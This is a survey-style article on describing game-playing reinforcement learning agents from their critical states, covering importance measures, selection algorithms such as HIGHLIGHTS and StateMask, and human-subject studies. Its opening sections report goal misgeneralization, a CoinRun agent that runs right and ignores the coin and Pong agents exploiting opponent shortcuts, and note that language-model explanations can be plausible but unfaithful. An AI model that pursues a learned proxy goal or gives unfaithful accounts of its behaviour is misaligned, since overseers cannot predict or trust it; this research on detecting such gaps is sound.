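# Describing a game-playing agent's strategy from its critical states

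## What critical states show and what a strategy description adds

Programs that learn games by trial and error can play very well even when their builders cannot tell how they do it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to describe such programs to people. One common method is to pick out critical states, the moments in a game when the program's choice makes a large difference to the outcome. A person can look through a few dozen of these in minutes. A strategy is a broader pattern in the program's choices, which holds over many situations and lets a person predict choices they haven't seen. Getting from critical states to a strategy is a separate problem that researchers have only partly solved.

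### The agent that ran past the coin

The video game CoinRun illustrates the difference between showing an agent's critical states and describing its strategy. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a much simpler relative of platform games like Sonic. A character starts at the far left of a level, with a coin at the far right and stationary and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

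The agent is the program that controls the character. The state is the situation in the game at one moment, and the observation is the part of it the agent receives (here, the pixels on the screen). After each action, the game returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent over millions of moves so that it collects more reward. This produces a policy, a rule held in the weights of a neural network that gives the agent's action or action probabilities in each state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-value as the total future reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on.

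Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels in which the coin, worth 10 points, was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same outcome. In the tests reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a script that cycled at random through rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

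If someone looked for the agent's critical states using only the training levels, the moment before a collision with an enemy would surely be among them. The agent can still expect the 10 points if it jumps but dies with nothing if it walks on, so the Q-values of the two actions lie far apart, and a method that looks for such gaps will select this moment. But an agent that is only trying to get as far right as possible also has to jump, since a dead character gets no further. "It seeks the coin" and "it runs right" predict the same jump at every enemy in every training level, so more clips of jumps would not show which description is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" if the true goal and its substitute lead to different behavior in them, and "non-distinguishing" if they don't. An ordinary CoinRun level is non-distinguishing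 throughout, even at the jumps that decide whether the agent survives.

Langosco and colleagues pointed out that the agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than simply running right. To test this, they made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the estimates of the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, peaked just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the same goal. This is a concern for selecting critical states from an agent's own value estimates, because those estimates may not match the strategy the agent follows.

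CoinRun suggests that one can't read an agent's strategy off its reward, since the reward there was only for the coin and the agent still learned a substitute goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. It is also hard to guess which substitute an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on coloured shapes in mazes and found that they usually followed shape rather than colour. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second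 stage with a different goal.

Their study gives some reason to think that there is a strategy to describe, though it used only toy mazes. For each agent, they fitted a score for each object using some pairs of objects, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although nothing in the training had required the agents to have orderly preferences.

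### What a description can claim

"It runs right" is a claim about what the agent does. Descriptions also contain claims about what the agent responds to and what it plans, and these need different evidence.

An agent's responses can suggest the wrong strategy, and the standard example is the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles return a ball. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. To the researchers watching, the agent seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. They then made saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. The maps showed that while the agent lined up the shot, its output depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The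 researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting this one opponent's predictability.

Maps can mislead too. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the maps of other Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, much as one would hope. Yet an agent that completely outplayed its opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle indicates the ball's height, and the agent had come to rely on that paddle. They argue that only altering the game can expose such shortcuts. When they altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways that make them no harder for people, every type of agent they tested scored worse overall. The description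 "It moves its paddle to meet the ball" would predict the Pong agent's moves well in ordinary play but would give the wrong reason for them.

Claims about plans go further still. A plan here is a course of future moves that the agent represents internally and that affects its present move. An agent can play well without having one. Dazeley et al. (2021) observe in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that an agent without a model of its environment is essentially learning a habit rather than a goal. A good habit would produce the same ten strong moves as a plan, so the moves alone do not show that the agent had the tenth in mind when it played the first, however certain an observer may feel.

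### The proposals of 2018 and 2019

Most early work on explaining agents dealt with single decisions after the fact. In *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne called for describing in advance how an agent is likely to behave across many situations. They wanted to help people who must choose between agents, work alongside one, or decide how much autonomy to give it. They set out the idea more fully in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019).

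Their framework has three parts. State extraction chooses which situations to show. World-state representation turns the agent's own data, which may be a large set of sensor readings, into features a person can understand. The summary interface presents the result as video or text and lets the user ask for more. The 2019 paper also defines the extraction problem formally. Given a simulator of the agent, the task is to choose either *k* pairs of a state and the agent's action in it, or the smallest set of pairs that meets some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space.

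The difficulty is choosing which states to show. Amir and colleagues suggested measuring a state's importance by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, but they saw that using importance alone can select many near-duplicates. A summary of a search-and-rescue robot might repeatedly show it avoiding collapses and never show what it does in a fire. So they added coverage and the likelihood of encountering a state in practice as criteria. They also suggested showing states in which two agents disagree. This comes closest to what is needed for CoinRun, though it would require a coin-seeking agent for comparison and levels with the coin out of its usual place.

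A summary made of critical states gives the user examples, and the user has to find the pattern in them. Some people may try to infer the agent's goals, while others may match new situations to the ones they have seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) simulated both approaches in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. Simulated users reconstructed the policy less accurately when the summary was built for a different approach from the one they used, and human subjects switched approaches depending on the context. Two careful users can therefore infer different strategies from the same examples.

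### Four steps from agent to text

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) object in *SySLLM* that example-based summaries leave too much to the viewer's interpretation, and they use a language model to find the patterns instead. Stating a pattern in text takes four steps: select states, render them (turn the raw game state into words, symbols or a picture), summarise, and verify.

Even with a good measure of importance, selection can fail because the state that would reveal the strategy may never occur in the recorded play. For example, no CoinRun training level has a coin in the middle, so play recorded on those levels can't include that situation. There is also no settled measure of importance. Saulières found eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, and their definitions of the term vary.

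Rendering a state as a caption can fail by omitting relevant facts or adding interpretation. A caption that lists enemies and platforms but not the coin's position omits the one fact that could distinguish the two accounts of the CoinRun agent. The caption "the agent runs towards the coin" adds an interpretation, while "the agent moves right, and the coin is to its right" describes only the agent's movement and the coin's position. Admoni and colleagues used fixed rules to caption what their agents saw and did in small grid worlds, which keeps interpretation out fairly well, but this will be harder in richer games.

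When a language model writes the summary, its training text about games can influence the description. Admoni and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible text that doesn't match what the agent does. For CoinRun, the game's name alone could lead a model to write that the agent is trying to get the coin.

A test does little to verify a description that could not have failed it. On ordinary levels, "it seeks the coin" would pass every time. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) build their method in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* around this point. They split a draft explanation into separate claims and treat each as a hypothesis. If a claim is that the agent makes a stone pickaxe to get iron, they can remove the iron from the state, run the agent again and see whether it still makes the pickaxe. They classify each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, and the final text presents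 only corroborated claims as established.

### Faithful, plausible, and true of the game

All such checks depend on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach and that researchers should measure it by degrees. An explanation can be much more plausible than it is faithful. When Kim and colleagues got explanations from a language model without any checking, the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions that followed from them came true.

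A sentence in a strategy description can also be true of the game without being true of the agent. For example, "The coin is the only source of reward" is true of CoinRun but a poor guide to where the agent will go. Kim and colleagues designed their benchmark with this problem in mind. They trained three agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game, with different rewards: one favoured diamonds, one favoured a full inventory, and one lost points for attacking monsters. A reader therefore cannot tell which of the three is playing from general advice about Crafter, even if the advice is sound.

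*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, gives a working definition of a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition also works well for agents. Someone who knows the game can often guess the next move unaided, so the fair test is to compare predictions made with the explanation to predictions made without it. The definition is looser than Jacovi and Goldberg's, though. As Pong shows, a description can predict well and still be wrong about the reasons, unless the related inputs include some in which the suspected reason is missing.

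### Kinds of test

Researchers have tested critical states and strategy descriptions in several ways, and a good result in one kind of test does not carry over to the others.

- Some tests use the agent alone. Researchers change its action at a selected state, or change the state, and see what follows. This can show that a state matters or that the agent responds to a feature, but not that a person would draw the right conclusion from either.
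- Others put selected states or explanations in front of people. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out two such tasks, predicting the agent's next action and naming its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. With the best of four types of explanation they were right 53.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. How well people felt they understood an explanation had no correlation with how often they were right.
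- Readers or experts can rate a written summary, or compare it with one by an expert. Ratings mostly measure plausibility.
- If the summary is a set of rules or a program, it can play in the agent's place. Fidelity, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent, then measures agreement in behaviour, whatever the agent's reasons.
- In a simulation test, a person or a language model reads the description and predicts the agent's actions in new states. This bears most directly on strategy, provided that some of the new states are distinguishing ones.
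- In games with exact solutions or very strong reference programs, researchers can check a description's statements about the position. That establishes what is true of the game.
- Evidence about plans has to come from inside the network. Researchers train probes, small models that read a given piece of information from the agent's internal activity, and then alter that activity to see whether the agent's move changes.

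## How critical states are measured and tested on the agent

While the ball in Pong is at the far end of the screen, the paddle can move either way, because there is plenty of time to correct it. When the ball is about to arrive, a wrong move loses the point. Measuring this difference requires choosing what to compare the agent's action with, such as the worst available action, an average one, or a small mistake the agent might really make. Researchers have chosen differently, and the choice affects which states a person sees.

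### Scores from the agent's own values

The simplest measures use numbers that the agent already computes. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, took the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here *s* is the state and *a* runs over the possible actions. By this measure, a state is important if a wrong action there can greatly reduce future reward. Amir and Amir admitted that the measure makes less sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst of them. For example, a car on an empty motorway could always swerve into the barrier, so every state along the motorway might look critical.

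Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting optimally:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

|A| is the number of actions and *t* is a threshold that the researcher sets. They also proposed a measure that needs no Q-values, namely that the policy's entropy in the state is below a threshold. Entropy is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one action and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. An agent that strongly prefers one action presumably does so because the choice matters.

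Low entropy in the policy only identifies critical states if the agent has a reason to be undecided elsewhere. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly certain of its action in every state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still scoring well. Even so, they found the Q-value measure more reliable, because the policy could raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as the way it cuts off out-of-range actions.

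Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, started from uncertainty about the result. Let R be the return, the total reward from now on. Before the agent has chosen an action, R has some variance. Once it has chosen, the variance is usually smaller, and the average reduction is a natural measure of how much the choice settles. By the law of total variance, this reduction equals the variance of the Q-values across actions:

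Var(R | s) − Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)] = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

Using Q-values is convenient because they are much easier to estimate than the whole distribution of returns. Karino and colleagues gave every action equal weight and counted the 10% of states with the highest scores as critical. They tested the measure in a 121-cell maze where a column of cliffs with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The score was highest in the gap, as it should be. However, the 10% rule counts a tenth of the states as critical even in a game where no choice of action matters much.

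### Two states that the measures rank differently

Suppose a state offers four actions with Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and 0. Three are fine and one, the pitfall, is a disaster. In another state the values are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and chess players would call the one good action an "only move". To calculate the entropy, assume a softmax policy at temperature 1, which gives each action a probability proportional to *e* raised to its Q-value.

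| Measure | Pitfall (10, 9, 9, 0) | Only move (10, 4, 4, 4) | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest Q-value | 10 | 6 | Pitfall |
| Variance of Q-values | 16.5 | 6.75 | Pitfall |
| Highest minus mean Q-value | 3 | 4.5 | Only move |
| Entropy of the policy, in nats (low = critical) | 0.98 | 0.05 | Only move |

The range and variance are large in the pitfall because one action is terrible. The gap to the mean is larger at the only move because most alternatives are bad. Both rankings are reasonable, since someone worried about accidents would probably want to see the pitfall, while the only move is more useful for judging the agent's skill.

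The entropy ranking also depends on the temperature. At temperature 10, which makes the policy much more random, the entropies are 1.33 for the pitfall and 1.35 for the only move, so the order reverses even though the Q-values haven't changed.

For agents that learn by imitating an expert, *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) defines criticality as the value lost under the worst small disturbance of the expert's action. A second network learns to find that disturbance within a fixed limit. This measure still uses the worst case but leaves out absurd actions, so the motorway would no longer count as critical unless a slight turn of the wheel were dangerous.

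*CARL* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that answers questions by searching the web. The researchers resampled the agent's action many times in each of 294 states and recorded how much the final reward varied. The reward barely varied in over half of the states, but its standard deviation was above 0.4 in about 10%. The states with high variance also had higher entropy, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues' rule assumes. This may be partly due to the method. If an agent is certain of its action, it will choose the same one on every draw, and the result will hardly vary however much that action matters. Resampling the agent's own actions therefore finds states where the agent is uncertain, which may not be those where a mistake would reduce the reward most.

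### Measuring the loss directly

All scores based on Q-values share a weakness: they are only as good as the agent's estimates. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard to check them against. They define the true criticality of a moment as the reward that the agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for *n* steps and then returns to its policy:

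c(t, n) = E[R | policy throughout] − E[R | *n* random actions from time *t*, then policy]

To estimate how critical the state at time *t* is, the method saves the game at that point and lets the agent play on. It then reloads the saved game many times, makes the agent act at random for *n* steps in each trial, and subtracts the average result from the undisturbed one. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and it is too slow to run during play.

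For a single random action, true criticality equals the gap between the best and the mean Q-value, provided that the Q-values are accurate and the agent takes its best action. It would be 3 for the pitfall and 4.5 for the only move. If the agent mistakenly took the action worth 0 in the pitfall, true criticality would be 0 − 7 = −7, because a random action would do better on average, but the range would still be 10. A summary based on the range can therefore include blunders, which a person deciding whether to trust the agent would probably want to see.

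Grushin and colleagues found only a weak, noisy relationship between true criticality and two easily computed measures, the range of the Q-values and the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities of the actions. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the agent lost almost nothing by taking up to four random actions at many of the moments with the highest values on these measures. In Pong, one agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its network appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations. So even when an agent plays almost perfectly, its network's outputs may not reliably show which moments matter.

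The harm also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. In Beamrider, one random action usually did little harm, but 16 in a row usually did some, even in states with low criticality scores. A single number per state can't show that a state may tolerate one random action but not several in a row.

The scores that take little compute are still somewhat useful. Grushin and colleagues converted them into safety margins, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of losses came in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins.

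### From scores to clips: the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

A score for each state is not yet a summary. Thousands of states may score highly, many of them a fraction of a second apart. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir selects a handful while the agent plays. With the settings they used for Ms. Pac-Man, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 games, and the algorithm always keeps the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
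2. In each state, it computes the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets in only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state already there, which then drops out.
4. The game continues for ten more states, and the algorithm saves the contents of its memory as the clip. The viewer will see 29 states of lead-up, the important state and ten states of aftermath.
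5. The algorithm considers no other state until 50 steps after the last one it chose, which prevents the clips from overlapping.

The algorithm works in a single pass, so it takes the first state that scores high enough rather than the best one nearby. If a ghost is closing in on Pac-Man and the score rises at every step, the algorithm may choose an early state and then skip the peak because of the waiting period. The clip's last ten states will often include the peak, but the algorithm has recorded the earlier state's lower score, so a later state can displace the clip more easily.

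The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the third step to avoid the near-duplicates that can result from selecting states by importance alone. For each new state, the algorithm finds the most similar state already in the summary, for example by the distance between their lists of features, and the new state can replace only that one.

Suppose a full summary contains two narrow escapes from ghosts, with scores of 100 and 95, and one visit to a power pellet, with a score of 40. A new escape scores 98 and most resembles the one that scored 95. Plain HIGHLIGHTS would drop the power pellet to make room, while the variant would drop the escape that scored 95 and keep the pellet. The variant needs a sensible measure of similarity, which is easy to define when a few features describe the state (Amir and Amir used seven) and much harder with raw pixels.

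Neither version corrects the Q-values themselves. Amir and Amir note that a badly trained agent might not recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the scores of several agents.

### Detectors that learn from results

Another approach learns which moments matter from the outcomes of games. *EDGE* (2021), by Guo, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that predicts a game's final reward from its states and actions. A neural network encodes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs give similar outputs, then reduces each step to one number, taking account of similar steps and similar games. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weight of each step serves as its importance.

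Guo and colleagues' explanation ranks the steps of a game by importance, although they call it "strategy-level". In the main version, the weights are the same for every game, so step 40 gets the same importance whatever the situation at that point. That can work if the agent's games all begin alike and develop similarly. For games that diverge, they suggest adding the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones, or using a small network to set the weights for each game.

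Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needed only video frames and final returns, with no record of the actions. Their Deep State Identifier has two parts: a predictor that estimates the return from the frames, and a detector that gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Three terms in the training objective shape the weights:

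- The predictor should still get the return right when it sees the frames multiplied by their weights.
- The sum of the weights should be small, or else the detector could simply mark every frame as critical.
- The predictor should do badly on what is left after removing the weighted frames, or else the detector could save on weights by missing some of the critical ones.

The researchers checked this in a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a locked door. They could mark the critical frames there by hand. With the first term alone, the detector scored 69% on a measure that combines missed frames and false alarms. With all three terms, it scored 80%. It also gave more weight to opening a door when the agent had the key than when it didn't.

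Both methods find moments that *predict* the result, though, and the agent's choice may not affect the result at those moments. Once the ball in Pong has passed the paddle, the frame perfectly predicts a lost point, but no action can prevent it. In a lost game that Guo and colleagues illustrate, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. The variance of the Q-values avoids this mistake in principle. Karino and colleagues show a frame from Breakout in which the paddle is already certain to hit the ball, and the variance is low because the agent's choice no longer matters.

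*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the agent's choices more directly, by interfering with them. At each step, a second network, the mask, takes in the state of the game and either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The mask is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the total reward close to the agent's usual total. The critical steps are those at which the mask lets the agent act. Across ten games, the reward with the mask in place differed from the original by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most.

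The method requires a minimum share of random actions, since a mask that never interferes would preserve the reward exactly. It also judges steps together rather than one at a time. If the agent has two chances to do something and needs only one, the mask can randomize its action at either chance as long as it leaves the other alone, and the randomized step will look unimportant.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training by assuming that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, so replacing the agent's actions can only lower the expected reward. The mask can then be trained to maximise the reward plus a small bonus for each action it replaces. This cut training time by 16.8% on average with similar results. The assumption fails wherever the agent chooses an action worse than the average random one.

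### Making the agent act at random

To test whether a method has found the right steps, researchers usually replace the agent's actions there and see how much the result changes. Guo and colleagues set the pattern. They take the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps, replay the game up to its start, make the agent act at random until its end, and let the agent finish the game. Their score is

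log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where *l* is the length of the run, *T* the length of the game, *d* the change in final reward and d_max the largest possible change. A low score is good. If a run covering 5% of the game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If it takes 20% of the game to do the same, the score is only about −0.9. The later StateMask and RICE papers reverse the sign, so that a high score is good. All three call it a fidelity score, although it has nothing to do with how often two policies agree.

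The change in the agent's win rate is easier to interpret. Over 500 games, Guo and colleagues made agents act at random at the 30 steps that EDGE most often ranked highly. In Pong, the win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for four other methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker, it fell by 35 points, little more than the 29 to 34 points for the other methods.

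Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test with StateMask, disturbing 10% of the steps. The figures are the fall in the share of games won, in percentage points:

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Best minus average Q-value | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
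| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

StateMask has the best results throughout the table, but the comparison has limits. Cheng and colleagues attribute the method in the last column to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues. But as they describe it, the method ranks states by how much reward the agent expects from there on, which is neither of the measures those researchers proposed. Expected reward is high when the agent is winning, whether or not its next action matters. The method in the column to the left is much closer to Huang and colleagues' formula. In StarCraft II, the spread between repeated runs was as large as most of the differences between methods. The You-Shall-Not-Pass agent lost 35 points with EDGE in that method's own paper but under 3 here, so the results evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

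The table also lacks a column for steps chosen at random. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for Pong, where random actions in 30 randomly chosen frames cut the share of wins by about 55 points. When their detector chose the frames, the fall was 78 points if they had trained it on the agent's own games and 86 if they had added games by other agents. The detector does better than random choice, but random choice produces most of the fall. If the set-ups are comparable, random choice would also have beaten all four methods that Guo and colleagues compared with EDGE in Pong.

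Liu and colleagues then tested the detector on agents not used to train it. The version trained on one agent now did worse than random choice, causing falls of 31 to 40 points, compared with 50 to 63 for random frames. The version trained on several agents still caused falls of 77 to 85 points. Critical states depend partly on the game and partly on the agent, and a detector trained on only one agent can't separate the two.

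Grushin and colleagues also point out that these tests penalise a method for choosing states that don't matter but tend not to penalise it for missing important ones. A method could score very well by finding only one kind of decisive moment, which would be a bad basis for describing a strategy.

### Whether repair helps

If the agent loses because of what it does at critical states, correcting it there should improve its play. The gains so far are small. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games up to ten times with random actions at the five consecutive steps ranked most critical, stored the actions that led to a win, and had the agent use them whenever it met the same state again. The win rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in Pong and by 2.9 and 1.2 in two other games. The same repair lowered the Pong agent's win rate by 3.7 points when it used steps from a rival method. Cheng and colleagues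 retrained agents from the critical steps that StateMask found and gained between 0.5 and 2.4 points in the four games they highlight.

In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues continued an agent's training from a mixture of normal starting positions and critical states, with a bonus for exploring. They then repeated this with randomly chosen states in place of the critical ones. In four games where simulated bodies move or reach for a target, the random states produced between 86% and 94% of the improvement that critical states did. In the running game HalfCheetah, the agent's score rose from 2,024 to 2,139 with critical states and to 2,132 with random ones. When the researchers retrained only from critical states, without the exploration bonus, the score reached 2,085, lower than the 2,133 from ordinary further training. They attribute the lower score to overfitting to a narrow set of starting points.

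Repair may be a poor test of criticality because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, an agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, leaving nothing to repair. In CoinRun, for example, the character's survival depends on jumping over an enemy, but an agent that always jumps correctly gains nothing from more practice. Better play after retraining may also come from the extra training and exploration rather than from the choice of states.

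Liu and colleagues used their detector to decide how many steps ahead a learning agent should look when it updates its Q-values. In the submarine game Seaquest, the average score rose from 1,987 to 4,147. But a search over fixed settings reached 3,937, and both methods' scores varied by around 400 points between runs. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding a bad setting.

### Language models that pick the moments

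Since 2025, researchers have also asked language models to find critical states in a written record of the game, so they don't have to train a detector. Tan, Yan and Yang (*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) converted each step into text and gave it to GPT-4o with the rules, instructions for reasoning about each state and an answer format. For Pong, the record gives the coordinates of the ball and both paddles. The model has to predict where the ball is heading, mark each step as crucial or not, suggest a better action if one is needed, and explain why.

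The researchers then retrained the agent with the suggested actions and with extra rewards from the language model. The average return rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in Pong and by 7% to 16% in three simulated walking and hopping games. Very little of this improvement can be credited to the choice of states, because the language model also supplied advice on how to play. In a fairer comparison, the researchers kept the model's rewards and changed only the method of choosing states. The average return was 0.5 in Pong and 3,891 in Hopper with states chosen by GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 and 3,802 with states chosen by StateMask. These differences are about as large as the spread between runs.

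Here too, a language model may draw on what it knows of the game rather than of the agent. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example. An agent walks to a key, picks it up, walks to a door and opens it. Because this agent's policy was flawed, one of the early states on the way to the key was also critical, meaning that a correction there would have improved its results. The researchers had a language model label critical states in 1,000 recorded games. It overlooked the agent's policy, which they had given it, and missed this state. Their own method scores states using an updated version of the policy, and the peaks in its scores matched those they computed from a known correct policy.

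A language model may identify critical states better if it can compare several attempts. In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), the model receives the best games so far and several recent attempts from the same starting state, and it names two to four key states at which the scores diverged. One finding might be that taking the lamp makes it possible to fight in the dark. The choice of states is based on differences between games that were played. This is still weaker evidence than a disturbance test, because two attempts that differ in whether the agent takes the lamp may also differ in everything that follows.

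### Why the agent acted as it did

If random actions at a state reliably make an agent lose the game, and hurt its results more than random actions elsewhere, then the choice at that state mattered for that agent and that version of the game. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's impression or on the agent's own estimates. But the test doesn't show why the agent chose its action. In CoinRun, random moves in front of an enemy lose the same reward whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or just running right. To tell these apart, one has to let the agent act freely and change the state instead, for example by moving the coin.

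Measures based on reward also miss habits that don't affect reward. For example, an agent might always pass obstacles on the left when passing on the right would do equally well. This habit is part of the agent's strategy because it can be used to predict the agent's choices. But the Q-values of left and right are equal, and disturbing the choice doesn't change the reward, so none of these measures would select those states.

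To get around this, Liu and colleagues trained their predictor to recognise which of two policies had produced a recording, instead of predicting the return. Both policies reached the goal in the grid world, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key. The predictor gave its highest weights to the frames inside that room. These frames characterise the policy even though the detour only adds some steps. The method needs a second policy for comparison, and a person still has to look at the frames and work out what they have in common. Cheng and colleagues likewise leave converting critical states into "human-understandable strategies" to future work.

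## Experiments in which people watch selected states

Researchers test what people learn from an agent's selected states by showing them clips and then giving them a task. Viewers may be able to choose the better of two agents just by seeing one make a bad mistake, but to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar place, they need to understand enough of its strategy to recognize a pattern that holds beyond the clips.

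### Choosing the better agent

To test their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty online workers watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each worker compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: five clips HIGHLIGHTS selected, five random clips, and the first five clips of the agent's play.

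The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The first clips misled people about the easiest pair, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game and viewers judged it worse for taking them.

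In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents. The diversity variant did even better on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Viewers often explained their choice between these two agents by pointing to a single event. The weaker agent's summary included a clip of a ghost catching it, while the stronger agent's summary showed it eating ghosts. This is a sensible way to choose, but viewers can do it without knowing how either agent generally plays.

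Identifying the better agent is harder when both are competent. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used agents for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. Their expert agent averaged 110,000 points, one with half as much training averaged 50,000, and one that saw less of the oncoming cars averaged 55,000. Seventy-four people took part, and those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to identify the better agent. Two good agents often have the same important states and act alike in them, so their summaries can look alike even if they play differently elsewhere. One clip of the expert leaping between logs also misled a viewer, who called the expert "very indecisive" and credited the weaker agent with a plan.

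The other participants saw states in which the two agents disagreed, an idea that Amir and Amir had raised for future work. To find these states, one agent plays while a program checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps before the program returns it to the point of disagreement. The importance of the disagreement is

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

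where s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two agents have reached after the same number of steps, and V adds up both agents' valuations of a state after putting them on a common scale. The agents then swap roles, so that each gets to decide which parts of the game come up.

For all three pairs, people chose the better agent significantly more often with the disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS. Part of the gain may be due to the format, because the disagreement clips showed both agents together, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers watched two separate videos. The disagreement measure also misses some behavior that a strategy description should include. If two cars overtake on different sides but end up in the same place, their disagreement score is zero, so a summary would leave out a habit of passing on one side.

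### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

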